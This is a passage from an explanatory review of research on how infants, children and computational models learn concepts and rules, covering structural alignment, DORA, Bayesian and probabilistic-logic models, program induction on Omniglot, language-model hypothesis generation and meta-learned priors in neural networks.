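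Kuehne and colleagues disagreed with Marcus over whether the infants had variables. Their program's generalisation kept some features of the syllables, although further comparison might remove enough of them to leave something close to pure variables. Gentner and Medina, in *Similarity and the development of rules*, present comparison as a bridge between judging by similarity and following rules. An experiment could distinguish the two views. If every training sentence began with a voiced consonant, alignment implies that infants would find new sentences with a voiceless opening a little less familiar, whereas a rule stated only in terms of A and B implies no difference.

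### Comparison in children and infants

In *Where Hypotheses Come From*, Christie and Gentner (2010) taught preschoolers made-up names for spatial patterns. After seeing one named pattern, the children strongly preferred to extend its name to an arrangement containing one of the same objects. After comparing two patterns with the same name, they were significantly more likely to choose the arrangement with the same relation. A second experiment indicated that the children had to compare the two patterns, not just see both. A learner who only ruled out meanings that didn't fit both patterns would have had the same information without comparing them. Comparison therefore seems to help children think of the relational meaning in the first place.

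Researchers studying relational learning in infants have mostly tested the relations "same" and "different". They show a baby a series of matching pairs, such as two identical toys, until the baby loses interest. They then show it new toys, and if it looks longer at a mismatched pair than at a matching pair, they infer that it has learned the relation. Other babies see mismatched pairs first. Ferry, Hespos and Gentner (2015), in *Prelinguistic Relational Concepts*, found that seven- and nine-month-olds did not generalise from one pair (26 infants) but did from four (64 infants).

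Anderson, Chang and colleagues then tested younger babies in *Comparison within pairs promotes analogical abstraction in three-month-olds*. They first showed 31 infants a series of up to six different pairs. When tested with new toys, the infants looked at the unfamiliar relation for 22 seconds on average and at the familiar one for 24, and so showed no sign of learning. Another 32 infants saw only two alternating pairs, such as two Elmo dolls and two pink blocks. They looked at the unfamiliar relation for 31 seconds and at the familiar one for 17, an effect size of 0.49.

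Alignment could explain why infants learn more from fewer examples. If new toys keep appearing, infants may attend to the toys themselves. Once the toys are familiar, infants can notice how the two in a pair relate and compare one pair with the next. Anderson and colleagues had also shown the infants some toys singly in the waiting room, to make them interesting as objects. When those toys appeared in test pairs, the infants no longer distinguished the two relations. Anderson and colleagues conclude that varied examples help learners with relations only if they can align the examples.

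The evidence that two pairs work better than six is weaker than the separate results suggest. When Anderson and colleagues compared the experiments directly, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). In the successful experiment, 4 of the 10 infants who saw the pairs of new toys at the start of the test looked longer at the unfamiliar relation, compared with 9 of the 11 who saw them at the end. Anderson and colleagues think the infants were still learning during the test.

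Chen, Forbus and colleagues, in *Simulating Infant Visual Learning by Comparison*, reproduced the pattern with a program that worked from photographs of the toys. They assumed that babies take in a toy slowly, so the program registered outlines and colours at the first showing of a pair and the toys' parts at the second. Only at the third could it compare the two toys and record "same" or "different". Two alternating pairs each appeared three times, but six pairs appeared only once each, so the program recorded no relation for them and had nothing to generalise. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but the result follows almost directly from the choice to require three showings. The infants could see some of the six pairs twice, so a program that needed only two showings might have predicted learning in both experiments.

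It is also unclear what the babies learned. Hochmann and colleagues (2018) argue that whenever an infant's behaviour seems to show a grasp of "same" or "different", researchers must ask which representation the infant used and whether something simpler than an abstract relation could explain the behaviour. One simpler candidate is entropy, the amount of variety in a display, which is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one.

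Older children's difficulties make the doubt more serious. In a standard test, a child sees a pair of pictures, such as two squares, and says which of two other pairs is more like it. Three-year-olds generally fail this test without help, even though three-month-olds appear to learn the same relations. In *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different*, Shivaram, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that four-year-olds succeeded without training (79 children in one experiment and 31 in another), and that those who explained their choices with relational words did better. The researchers reject entropy as an explanation because people and pigeons would need hundreds of trials to learn to detect such a small difference in entropy. But their argument concerns children choosing between pictures, and does not establish what a baby responds to when it looks longer at a pair of toys.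 Gentner (2021) accepts that infants' abstractions may be more concrete than adult concepts and may not last beyond the task.

### DORA: building relations from features

Chen and colleagues gave their program ready-made labels for "same" and "different". In *A Theory of the Discovery and Predication of Relational Concepts*, Doumas, Hummel and Sandhofer tried to explain how a learner could build relations from something simpler. Their 2008 model, DORA (Discovery Of Relations by Analogy), is a network that at first represents an object only as a list of features. An elephant might be linked to "big", "animal" and "grey", with no feature marked as more important than another.

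DORA learns a property by comparing two objects that have it. When the network activates an elephant and a bear together, each passes activity to its own features. The shared features, "big" and "animal", receive activity from both and become about twice as active as the others. DORA then adds a new unit and connects it to the features in proportion to their activity. The unit stands for a rough version of "big" that includes "animal". Comparing a house with a truck gives another rough version that includes "rectangular". When DORA compares the two versions, "big" keeps its full connection strength of 1, while "animal" and "rectangular" fall to about 0.5. Further comparisons weaken the connections to irrelevant features even more.

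The new unit is a predicate, which DORA can apply to any object, as the word "big" applies to many things. DORA uses timing to link a predicate temporarily to its object. To represent "Fido is bigger than Sara", it repeatedly activates the units for "larger", "Fido", "smaller" and "Sara" in that order. "Fido" fires right after "larger", which marks Fido as the larger one. If Sara outgrew Fido, the same four units would fire in the order "larger", "Sara", "smaller", "Fido".

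An earlier model, LISA, made each role fire at the same time as its object. That scheme works only if roles and objects have separate sets of features, because otherwise the network could not separate the role's features from the object's. In DORA, roles and objects share one set, so "big" can start as a feature of an elephant and become a predicate. The drawback is that each role and each object takes up its own place in working memory. If people can hold four or five items, they can hold only about two role-object pairs at once.

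DORA learns relations by joining predicates. Suppose it represents a dog of size 6 and a cat of size 4. A built-in comparator attaches "more" to the dog's size and "less" to the cat's. DORA then retrieves an earlier case, a bear of size 9 and a fox of size 5, and matches the dog with the bear as the larger animals and the cat with the fox as the smaller ones. The units for the dog and cat fire in turn, which makes the units for the bear and fox fire in turn as well. DORA adds a unit that stays active through the whole cycle and connects to the units for both the bear and the fox, which gives it the relation "the bear is bigger than the fox". At first the relation means something like "size 9 is bigger than size 5", but comparison with other cases removes the particular sizes.

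DORA matched several findings about children. On one task, none of ten two-year-olds, seven of ten three-year-olds and all ten four-year-olds could match things by a shared relation. Of ten simulated learners at each age, one, eight and ten could do so. DORA also offers an explanation for why children tend to think, mistakenly, that anything that sleeps has eyes. The model would keep "has eyes" in its concept of sleeping until it met a counterexample.

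Doumas and colleagues still supplied DORA's features and its comparator, which already treats size as a scale. They leave open where the features behind a relation such as "loves" come from. Whether a system could find suitable features in raw images is a separate problem.

### Choosing comparisons, handling exceptions and being sure

A learner who learns by comparison needs some way to choose what to compare. Doumas and colleagues calculate that comparing everything with everything else would produce about *t*² new predicates from *t* objects, and about *t*⁴ if the learner then compared all the predicates. For 100 objects, that is 10,000 and then 100 million. They reply that children don't compare arbitrary things, and suggest that shared names and adults' instructions limit the choice, though they "can only speculate".

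Some evidence supports the reply. Doumas and colleagues describe an experiment by Kotovsky and Gentner in which children had to match, for example, circles of increasing size with squares of increasing darkness. The younger children did poorly when the problems came in random order, but many succeeded without feedback when easy matches came first. Seeing similar examples close together may therefore start the process. Kandaswamy, Forbus and Gentner propose in *Modeling Learning via Progressive Alignment using Interim Generalizations* that people form temporary generalisations in working memory when successive examples are very similar. DORA also learned "bigger than" when it chose its own comparisons from memory, although it needed more comparisons than when the modellers chose the pairs.

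Each of these suggestions applies to a different situation, and nobody has combined them into a general theory of what a learner will compare. Bayesian models have a similar gap in how hypotheses are chosen.

If a method keeps only what all the examples share, one misheard sentence could delete a relation that a hundred others had supported. Kuehne and colleagues tested their program with errors by altering one sound feature in every sentence, and it still told the patterns apart. However, the errors affected only the sounds, most of which the program would have discarded anyway. The program could also set aside a sentence that was too unlike the rest and use it to start another category. Kuehne and colleagues thought that learning on a larger scale would require more statistics, so that the program would lose details more gradually.

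Chen and colleagues used a later program that works this way. It counts how often each statement recurs and deletes those present in fewer than a fifth of the examples. After six sentences, it would keep a relation found in five of them and delete a detail found in only one.

Confidence is harder for the structural account to explain. A rule such as ABB either fits a sentence or does not, and the rule alone gives no reason to prefer it to "any three syllables", which fits the same examples. Alignment does prefer narrow descriptions, because it keeps everything the examples share. But adding an example can only remove details from the description, so the category should get broader or stay the same. When people hear "fep" applied to one Dalmatian and then to three more, they interpret the word more narrowly.

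The counts in the later program do not solve this. They give each statement a degree of support, but a statement that holds in 3 of 3 examples scores the same as one that holds in 30 of 30, whereas a Bayesian learner would usually be much more confident after 30. The program keeps the counts it would need, but turning them into degrees of confidence would also take a likelihood and a prior, as in Bayes' rule.

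## Composing rules: the limit of fixed Bayesian networks and the combined account

Bayes' rule provides the degrees of confidence that rules and structural alignment lack, and a rule with variables applies to items a learner has never encountered. A learner could have both advantages by using Bayes' rule to weigh hypotheses that are rules. Ordinary Bayesian networks, such as those for blickets and burglar alarms, cannot represent such rules, because each network has a fixed set of variables and each variable has a fixed list of values.

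### A table with no row for "fe"

Suppose a network describes three-syllable sentences with one variable per syllable and an arrow from the second syllable to the third. If the learner knows eight syllables, the third syllable's table has eight rows, one for each possible second syllable, and eight columns, one for each possible third. A learner who hears only ABB sentences finds that "ti" follows "ti", "na" follows "na", and so on through the eight rows.

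She then hears two new syllables, "wo" and "fe". The table can grow to ten rows and ten columns, but the new rows hold no data. Suppose she has heard each familiar syllable four times in second place, and that she began by counting every entry as seen once, a common way to start without favoring any syllable. The probability that "ti" follows "ti" is now 5/14, or 0.36, against 0.07 for each other syllable. In the row for "fe", all ten syllables still have a probability of 0.1, so "wo fe fe" is no more probable than "wo fe wo". A thousand more sentences of familiar syllables would not change this, because she updates each row only with sentences that have its syllable in second place.

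A Bayesian network with a different prior could extend the repetition to new syllables, but only if the modeller supplies the relation "same as". Each row's prior could favour the entry where the third syllable matches the second, and the learner could estimate the strength of this preference from all the rows together, as in Kemp's hierarchical models. After eight rows in which a syllable followed itself, she would expect "fe" to follow "fe". However, the row and column labels are arbitrary names in the network, so shuffling the columns would make no difference to it. The prior can favour the right entry in the row for "fe" only if the modeller has already paired each row with the column for the same syllable, and ABA would require another pairing.

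Another repair adds a yes-or-no variable that records whether the third syllable is the same as the second. The learner then only has to discover that the answer is always "yes", which also applies to "fe". But if the network had to work out the answer from its own tables, it would need an entry for every pair of syllables, and it would have none for "fe" with "fe". So some procedure outside the tables has to compare the syllables.

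Overlan, Jacobs and Piantadosi (2017), in *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, raise a similar objection to an earlier Bayesian model of ABA patterns, in which a slot could hold the instruction "equal to the first syllable". Because that model starts with variables, it cannot explain why learners come to consider them. They add that building in a test of sameness would leave out the hard part of learning that "Children throw food" and "Beatrix drives cars" share a pattern, since nouns don't look or sound alike.

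A network could also describe syllables by features of their sounds, with a small table for each feature. One table could record that a voiced consonant follows a voiced one. The network could then copy a new syllable whose features were all familiar, but it would fail on any feature value that never occurred in training, as Marcus's copying network failed on the last binary digit.

A fixed Bayesian network needs another hand-made prior or variable for each new pattern, whereas people can combine the relations they know into new rules. This limitation doesn't count against Bayes' rule. It may not count against a built-in sense of sameness either, since babies might well be born able to notice repetition.

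### Networks with objects and logic

Computer scientists had met this limit in other fields, and from the late 1990s they extended Bayesian networks in several ways. Probabilistic relational models, which Daphne Koller, Avi Pfeffer and others developed, add classes of objects and relations between them. The burglar alarm network describes one house and two neighbours. A relational model has one table that applies to every alarm, another that applies to every neighbour, and a rule that neighbours may phone about alarms in houses next to theirs. Given a list of houses and residents, a computer can generate an ordinary network for the whole street, and evidence about one alarm improves predictions about the rest. However, if "syllable" is an attribute with eight possible values, the shared table still has no row for the new syllable "fe".

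Brian Milch, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced BLOG (Bayesian Logic) in 2005. It can reason about objects that nobody has listed in advance. If an owner gets two calls from voices she doesn't recognise, they may come from two neighbours or from one who phoned twice. A BLOG model assigns probabilities to the number of neighbours and to who made each call, so it can weigh both possibilities. It can likewise treat a new syllable as another member of a set whose size the learner didn't know.

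Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos presented in 2006, attaches a weight to each of a set of logical rules. The probability of a possible state of the world is

P(world) = exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / Z

where *n*₁ is the number of cases in which the first rule holds, *w*₁ is its weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the only rule is "in every sentence, the third syllable is the same as the second", with a weight of 3. A world with one exception is then less probable than a world with none by a factor of e³, or about 20. The rule covers "wo fe fe" because it refers to every sentence and mentions no particular syllable. Markov logic thus gives a rule the full generality of logic while tolerating exceptions.

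In most applications of these systems, a person writes the classes, relations or rules, although computer scientists have developed ways to search for them in data. A theory of human learning has to explain how the learner finds the rule.

### Rules that a grammar generates

In the combined account, learners have a small stock of parts and a grammar for joining them, and they use Bayes' rule to choose among the resulting rules. The grammar defines both the hypothesis space, which can be infinite, and the prior. Longer rules tend to have lower prior probability because building them takes more choices, each with a probability below 1.

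A small grammar shows how this works. The language has ten syllables, including "wo" and "fe". To build a rule, the learner starts with "any three syllables" and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the rule is finished, and if it lands tails, she adds a condition and tosses again. Each condition is equally likely to require that two places match, that two places differ, or that one place holds a particular syllable. She chooses the places, and the syllable if one is needed, at random.

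"Any three syllables" requires one toss, so its prior is 1/2. "The second and third match" requires a tail, the choice of a matching condition (1/3), the choice of these two places from three possible pairs (1/3) and a head, so its prior is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/36. Adding "the first and second differ" multiplies this by 1/18. The table leaves out other ways of writing the same rule. Now she hears "la ta ta", "gai mu mu" and "ko ga ga", and assumes that the speaker picks sentences at random from those the rule allows.

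| Rule | Prior | Sentences allowed | After 1 example | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three syllables | 1/2 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Second and third match | 1/36 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Second and third match, first and second differ | 1/648 | 90 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The probabilities compare only these three rules. After three examples, "wo fe fe" is about 600 times as probable as "wo fe wo", although the learner has heard neither "wo" nor "fe". The strict ABB rule also fits the examples, but it allows only slightly fewer sequences than the rule in the second row, so it would take 28 examples to become more probable. The grammar still contains "match" as a primitive, and where primitives come from is a separate problem. But the same few parts also produce the rules ABA, AAA and "starts with ti and ends with a repeated syllable" without further work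 by the modeller.

In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) tested a model of this kind, called Rational Rules, against how people learn categories of objects. Each object has several yes-or-no features. A rule consists of one or more lists of conditions on those features, and an object fits the rule if it meets every condition in at least one list.

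The model averages over every possible bias of the coin, which gives a 1/6 chance of adding exactly one item and then stopping. For objects with four features, the rule "feature 1 is absent" has a prior of 1/6 (one sense) × 1/6 (one condition) × 1/4 (which feature) × 1/2 (absent or present), or 1/288. (The figure printed in the paper is half this, apparently by mistake.) A rule with two senses of two conditions each, using all four features, has a prior of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, about 59,000 times smaller. Reusing one of the features in both senses makes a rule of that length nearly three times as probable, so the model tends to concentrate on few features, as people do.

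Rational Rules also allows for mistakes in the data. Each example that a rule gets wrong multiplies the rule's likelihood by e⁻ᵇ, where *b* is the model's only adjustable setting apart from the one for random slips in people's responses. In an experiment designed by Medin and Schaffer, a one-feature rule gets two of the nine training objects wrong, while a rule with four conditions gets them all right. The simple rule is more probable until e²ᵇ exceeds 59,000, at a *b* of about 5.5.

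Showing the training objects several times has the same effect as raising *b*, so the model predicts that people will start with simple, imperfect rules and move to accurate, complicated ones. Participants in a later experiment by McKinley and Nosofsky made this shift. The model accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in their answers after one round of training, with *b* at 1, and 95 per cent at the end, with *b* at 7.

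On Medin and Schaffer's task, the model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how often people put each of 16 objects in category A. Two older models did about as well, but each had at least four adjustable parameters. The result also answers an old objection to rules, that they are all or nothing while people find some members of a category more typical than others. One object was absent from training but similar to most of category A, and people put it in that category 82 per cent of the time, about as often as the best training example. The model predicts a high figure because most of the probable rules include that object.

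These classic tasks trained people on at least half of the possible objects. To test learning from few examples, Goodman and colleagues drew amoeba-like creatures with seven yes-or-no features, giving 128 possible creatures. In each run, an undergraduate saw three to six members of a species and two non-members for 15 to 30 seconds, then classified all 128. With no settings fitted to the data, the model gave people's answers an average probability of about 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Fitting two settings to each run raised this to about 0.71. The improvement over guessing was modest, partly because several simple rules could fit most of the examples and people differed in which they chose. One participant's answers agreed 97 per cent of the time with a one-feature rule that got one of the five examples wrong, although another one-feature rule fitted all five. Most people seemed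 to use one or two of the seven features.

Rational Rules cannot express ABB any better than the syllable table can. Its conditions compare a feature with a fixed value, so it would need a list of eight cases: the second syllable is "ti" and the third is "ti", or the second is "na" and the third is "na", and so on. This list would have a very small prior and would not cover "fe". The grammar needs variables to express ABB briefly.

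### Programs with variables

Overlan and colleagues used a grammar that generates small programs. Their program for the ABA pattern picks a part at random and stores it as *x*₁, picks a different part and stores it as *x*₂, and outputs *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₁. The first and last parts match because the program uses one stored item twice, so it needs no test of sameness. Running the program repeatedly yields every ABA object and nothing else. Its random choices also determine the likelihood of each object, which is 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20 when there are five possible parts.

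In one experiment, 120 adults saw three pictures of objects made of joined parts, then chose which of 24 other objects belonged to the same kind. Each person learned one of four concepts: an ABA pattern (matching first and last parts), a fixed first part followed by a matching pair, three different parts, or a ring of four identical parts around a fifth. In the ABA group, about half accepted an object that had the right pattern but was made entirely of new parts. Models based on resemblance gave such objects low ratings and wrongly gave higher ratings to objects that shared parts with the examples but broke the pattern. For most of the concepts, the program model's predictions had a correlation above 0.9 with people's answers.

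The model also explained a smaller effect. People were more willing to accept an object with three identical parts (AAA) as ABA than one whose first and last parts differed. A slightly shorter program that doesn't require *x*₂ to differ from *x*₁ also allows AAA. It gives each ABA object a probability of 1/25, compared with 1/20 under the stricter program, so three examples raise the odds of the stricter program by a factor of less than two.

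To see whether using a variable makes a rule harder to think of, Overlan and colleagues compared two grammars. In the first, every program had to store its parts before using them, so storing put no program at a disadvantage. In the second, storing was optional and made a program longer. After three example objects, each with no repeated parts, the second grammar favoured the rule "any three parts", which needs no storing. People instead rejected objects with repeated parts, as the first grammar predicted. Overlan and colleagues conclude that people bind variables automatically and with almost no effort. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from 23 people in one condition, because the two grammars did about equally well on the other three concepts.

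Zhou, Feinman and Lake, in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, asked whether one grammar could cover several ways of combining parts. Some concepts, such as "bicycle", fix how the parts fit together. Others, such as "vehicle", allow many combinations of parts, and "a pair of x" requires only that something appear twice. For each kind, they invented "alien figures" made of one to three angular shapes joined along their sides. Participants saw up to six figures with a shared name and judged 9 to 13 others. The grammar could attach parts, rotate a figure, require a certain part, and apply an operation to a variable, as in "attach x to x".

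The answers of 77 people correlated with the model's predictions at 0.90. Removing variables from the grammar lowered the correlation to 0.84, and removing the ability to require a certain part lowered it to 0.81. The drops came mainly from the concepts that needed the missing operation. A model that measured similarity between written descriptions of the figures also reached 0.81, nearly matching the grammar without variables, but one that compared images using the features of a trained neural network reached only 0.58. The grammar's advantage was clearest for abstract rules and for exact arrangements of parts.

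Zhou and colleagues had fitted the grammar's probabilities to people's answers, which makes the 0.90 less surprising, but the fitted values also show what people assumed. The fitted probability that a concept does not depend on rotation was 0.999. People kept accepting rotated figures even after seeing several examples that all faced the same way. Under the size principle, each of those examples should have made "this way up only" more probable. The prior against that hypothesis was evidently very strong, perhaps because names for real objects seldom depend on which way up the objects are.

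In a second experiment, people built new members of each category on a screen. They did things that Zhou and colleagues had not expected from the grammar, such as supplying the one orientation missing from a set. To capture these habits, the researchers had to add neural networks to the programs.

### Handwritten characters

The best-known test of the combined account starts from raw images. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum collected Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, and recorded the pen movements as well as the finished images. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning, represents each character as a program for drawing it.

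To generate a character, the model first picks a number of strokes. It builds each stroke from a library of short pen movements, where the choice of each movement depends on the one before. It then picks a relation that sets where the stroke begins: at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of the earlier strokes. A capital T, for instance, could be a horizontal stroke and a downward stroke that begins partway along it. To draw one example of the character, the model adds wobble to the strokes, shifts their starting points slightly, stretches or tilts the whole figure, and simulates ink on paper.

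The model learned the movements, the usual number of strokes and the normal amount of variation from 30 of the alphabets. This knowledge forms a hierarchical prior, so experience with old characters makes new ones easier to learn. Given one image of a new character, the model looks for programs that could have drawn it and keeps the five best. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, it adjusts these programs to fit that image and calculates how probable the image is under them.

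In the main test, people and models saw one handwritten character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, written by another person. Random guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time.

| Learner | Errors |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% |
| People (40) | 4.5% |
| Neural network designed for this task | 8.0% |
| Program model without learned variation between drawings | 11.0% |
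| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |
| Program model limited to one stroke | 14.0% |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% |

The two reduced versions of the program model made three to four times as many errors as the full one, so both its learned knowledge of handwriting and its division of characters into strokes contributed to its accuracy. When Lake and colleagues trained the models on only five alphabets, the program model's error rate rose to about 4 per cent, and the convolutional network's rose to between 22 and 24 per cent.

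The program could also draw new examples of a character. Judges saw nine examples drawn by people next to nine drawn by the program and tried to say which set came from the machine. They were right 52 per cent of the time, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When judges watched films of the drawing process, they were right 59 per cent of the time, so the program's order and direction of strokes were slightly less convincing. The program also invented characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, and judges were right about these 49 per cent of the time.

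The comparison with neural networks was not quite even, because the program learned from recordings of pen movements as well as images, and Lake and colleagues had built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes. Overlan and colleagues also point out that the programs it learns all have the same overall form, so it fills in a template instead of finding new kinds of rule.

Accuracy on the test no longer separates programs from networks. *Local Contrast Learning* (2018) reports a network that made 1.1 per cent errors on the same 20-way task, fewer than either people or the program. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) explains that results became harder to compare because many researchers adopted an easier version, in which the characters come from different alphabets. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still describes the program as the previous record holder on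 the harder version among systems trained without altered copies of the images. In the scores it collects, the program's accuracy fell only from 96.7 to 95.8 per cent when the training set was cut to a minimum, while that of a popular type of network fell from 86.3 to 69.9. The test therefore still supports the claim that built-in knowledge of strokes reduces the experience a learner needs, but it doesn't support the claim that only a program can recognise a character from one example.

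### Language models as a source of hypotheses

A grammar can generate far more rules than anyone could check, and searching through them takes a lot of computation as the rules get longer. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models to suggest hypotheses, while still using a separate calculation to evaluate them.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) gives each hypothesis two forms, an English description and a short computer program. The prior depends on the description. In a version of the number game, each extra word makes a rule about 2.7 times less probable before any examples are given. The likelihood depends on whether the program reproduces the examples when run, with a small allowance for errors. The method keeps a limited set of hypotheses. After each new example,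 a language model suggests revisions, and the method reweighs all the hypotheses and drops the improbable ones.

In a comparison with people who had learned 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, the model predicted which rules people found hard far better than an earlier symbolic model did. It used five suggestions per example, while the earlier model tried up to 500,000 programs per example. For 70 of the 100 easier rules, the newer model also came closest to people's improvement from one example to the next.

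The model also reproduced an order effect in the number game. People who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to settle on "numbers around 30" and stayed with it when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. When 31 came near the end, people settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31. An ideal Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion in either order, but a learner who can keep only a few hypotheses may drop the better one before the evidence for it arrives. Letting the model keep fewer hypotheses strengthened the effect, and so did distracting the human participants.

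In a third comparison, people played Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule. The model again predicted their answers better than a Bayesian model made specially for the game. The match improved as Piriyakulkij and colleagues allowed the model more computation and then got worse, which they take as a sign that people's reasoning is limited. The amount of computation is therefore also an adjustable setting when fitting people's answers. The language model alone did not behave like people in these tasks, but they mainly used GPT-4, from 2023, and the finding may not hold for newer models.

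The same method can build a whole probability model for a single situation. The burglar alarm network has no variable for whether Mary is on holiday, so it cannot use that information if someone mentions it. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, argue that people handle this by building a small mental model for each situation, with only the variables that matter. In their system, a language model reads a description, lists the relevant variables and how they depend on one another, and writes a probabilistic program. A standard algorithm then runs the program to calculate the answers, so they are at least consistent with one another.

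Participants read about matches in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, then estimated the athletes' strength and their effort or accuracy in particular matches, and predicted future results. In the first two experiments, with 78 and 80 people, the system's average estimates generally matched people's about as well as the estimates from two halves of the participants matched each other.

The third experiment added comments that other people had invented, such as that an athlete had taken an energy drink or pulled a shoulder muscle. The programs that Wong and colleagues had written by hand for each sport could not use these comments. The new system could, and it matched the judgements of 20 people substantially better than the language model alone. Its advantage over the language model was smaller in the other experiments and disappeared for biathlon.

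The system had trouble inventing concepts missing from its example programs. It could not represent an injury that affects only later matches until Wong and colleagues gave it operations for reasoning about time.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) applies the approach to people's mistakes on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. A language model wrote 93,855 programs for 723 puzzles, each a method that might have led people to a wrong answer. Removing invalid and duplicate programs left 8,246. If people's errors reveal more about their methods than their successes do, as Marr suggested, this collection could be valuable. But each program was written to explain an error already observed, and many programs can produce the same wrong grid, so the collection would be more convincing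 if it predicted the same people's errors on new puzzles.

The language model now determines which hypotheses the learner can consider. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes a Zendo player that starts from one picture and asks a language model for five rules about each of seven kinds of property, such as colour and touching. If none of these 35 rules is close to the hidden rule, the player cannot find it until the language model suggests something better. The paper tests AI agents and does not address how people play.

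*Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026) identifies this as the bottleneck of such systems. An informative test eliminates many hypotheses at once, and the learner then depends on the language model for good replacements. More cautious tests are less informative in theory but can lead to steadier progress because the language model's suggestions remain consistent.

The language model also brings an inductive bias. Because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the rules it suggests are likely to be ones that people find natural. This probably helps explain why five suggestions can predict people better than 500,000 mechanically generated programs. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot learn what the language model does not already understand, and that it does not explain how people develop their abilities without so much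 text.

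## Neural networks that learn quickly without built-in symbols

The last systems in the previous section used a language model to propose rules and a separate calculation to weigh them. Some researchers think a neural network needs neither the written rules nor the calculation. After training on thousands of small learning problems, it can generalise from a few examples much as a Bayesian learner would, and combine rules much as a symbolic program would, without being given Bayes' rule or variables. Computer scientists call this kind of training meta-learning, or learning to learn.

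### How a network learns to learn

Ordinary training of a neural network starts from random weights (the strengths of its connections) and works on a single task. After each example, a learning algorithm changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. This usually takes a great many examples, because random weights contain little useful inductive bias. Meta-learning spreads the training over many tasks, in rounds:

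1. The training program samples a task from a large family, for example a made-up category or a miniature language.
2. It shows the network a few examples from that task.
3. It asks about new items from the same task and scores the network's predictions.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the network would have done better on the new items.
5. It drops the task and starts again with another.

Unlike ordinary training, which optimizes a network to fit its examples, this procedure optimizes it to generalize from a few examples to other cases.

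Researchers present the examples in one of two ways. In some studies, they briefly train a temporary copy of the network on the examples, then use the copy's mistakes on the new items to adjust the original's starting weights. In others, they put the examples in the network's input together with the question and keep the weights fixed for the whole task, so the network adapts only through its input. Computer scientists call this in-context learning, and language models do it when a prompt contains a few worked examples.

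The training procedure produces a prior without specifying one explicitly. Suppose the training program creates 10,000 tasks for the number game with two possible concepts. In 9,000 tasks the concept is the even numbers up to 100, and in 1,000 it is the powers of two from 2 to 64. Each task begins with one number drawn at random from the concept. The number 16 will come up in about 180 of the even-number tasks (one in 50) and about 167 of the powers-of-two tasks (one in six). The network must then estimate the probability that 10 also belongs to the concept. The number 10 belongs in 180 of those 347 tasks, or 52 per cent. If the penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, the average penalty is lowest when the network's estimate is 0.52, the same figure that Bayes' rule gave for this game.

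The mix of tasks therefore acts as the prior, and the way the program draws examples determines the likelihood. If the program picked numbers from 1 to 100 without regard to the concept and then labelled them, 16 would come up in about 90 even-number tasks and 10 powers-of-two tasks. The best answer for the number 10 would then be 0.9, as it is under weak sampling. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give an example with pictures in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* A network that practises on categories defined by shape should acquire a shape bias, but if the labels on the new items were reversed, it should acquire a colour bias. Kemp's hierarchical models learned such biases by explicit inference.

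The network's predictions match Bayes' rule closely only if the network is flexible enough, has trained for long enough, and is given a new task that resembles its training tasks. The training procedure does not control what the network does with kinds of tasks it was not trained on.

### Copying a symbolic prior into a network

Researchers can choose a network's prior by choosing its practice tasks. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) takes its prior from a Bayesian model of formal languages by Yang and Piantadosi. A formal language is a set of strings that obey a rule. For example, the rule "an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B" allows strings such as ACF, ACB and ACCF. A grammar builds the rules from a few parts, including "one or more copies of", and gives simpler rules a higher prior probability.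 McCoy and Griffiths sampled many languages from this prior and had a network practise learning them by predicting the next letter of each string. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence one item at a time.

They then tested it on 56 languages it had not practised on, giving it between 1 and 10,000 strings to learn from. The network needed about as many strings as the Bayesian learner, while an identical network without the practice needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days per language, and the practised network never took more than two and a half minutes.

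This speed allowed McCoy and Griffiths to use 8.5 million words of real English spoken by parents to their children, too much for the Bayesian learner to handle. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The practised network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. A prior should make little difference with so much data. With one thirty-second of the text and a much smaller network, the gap was wider, with the practised network scoring 51.2 and the ordinary one 57.4.

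The clearest gains came on sentences related to the distilled prior. Its "one or more copies of" part is relevant to sentences with repeated phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", and the practised network usually did better than the other as the number of these phrases increased. When McCoy and Griffiths removed the sentences related to the prior from one of their grammar tests, the two networks scored almost the same, at 73.3 and 73.2 per cent.

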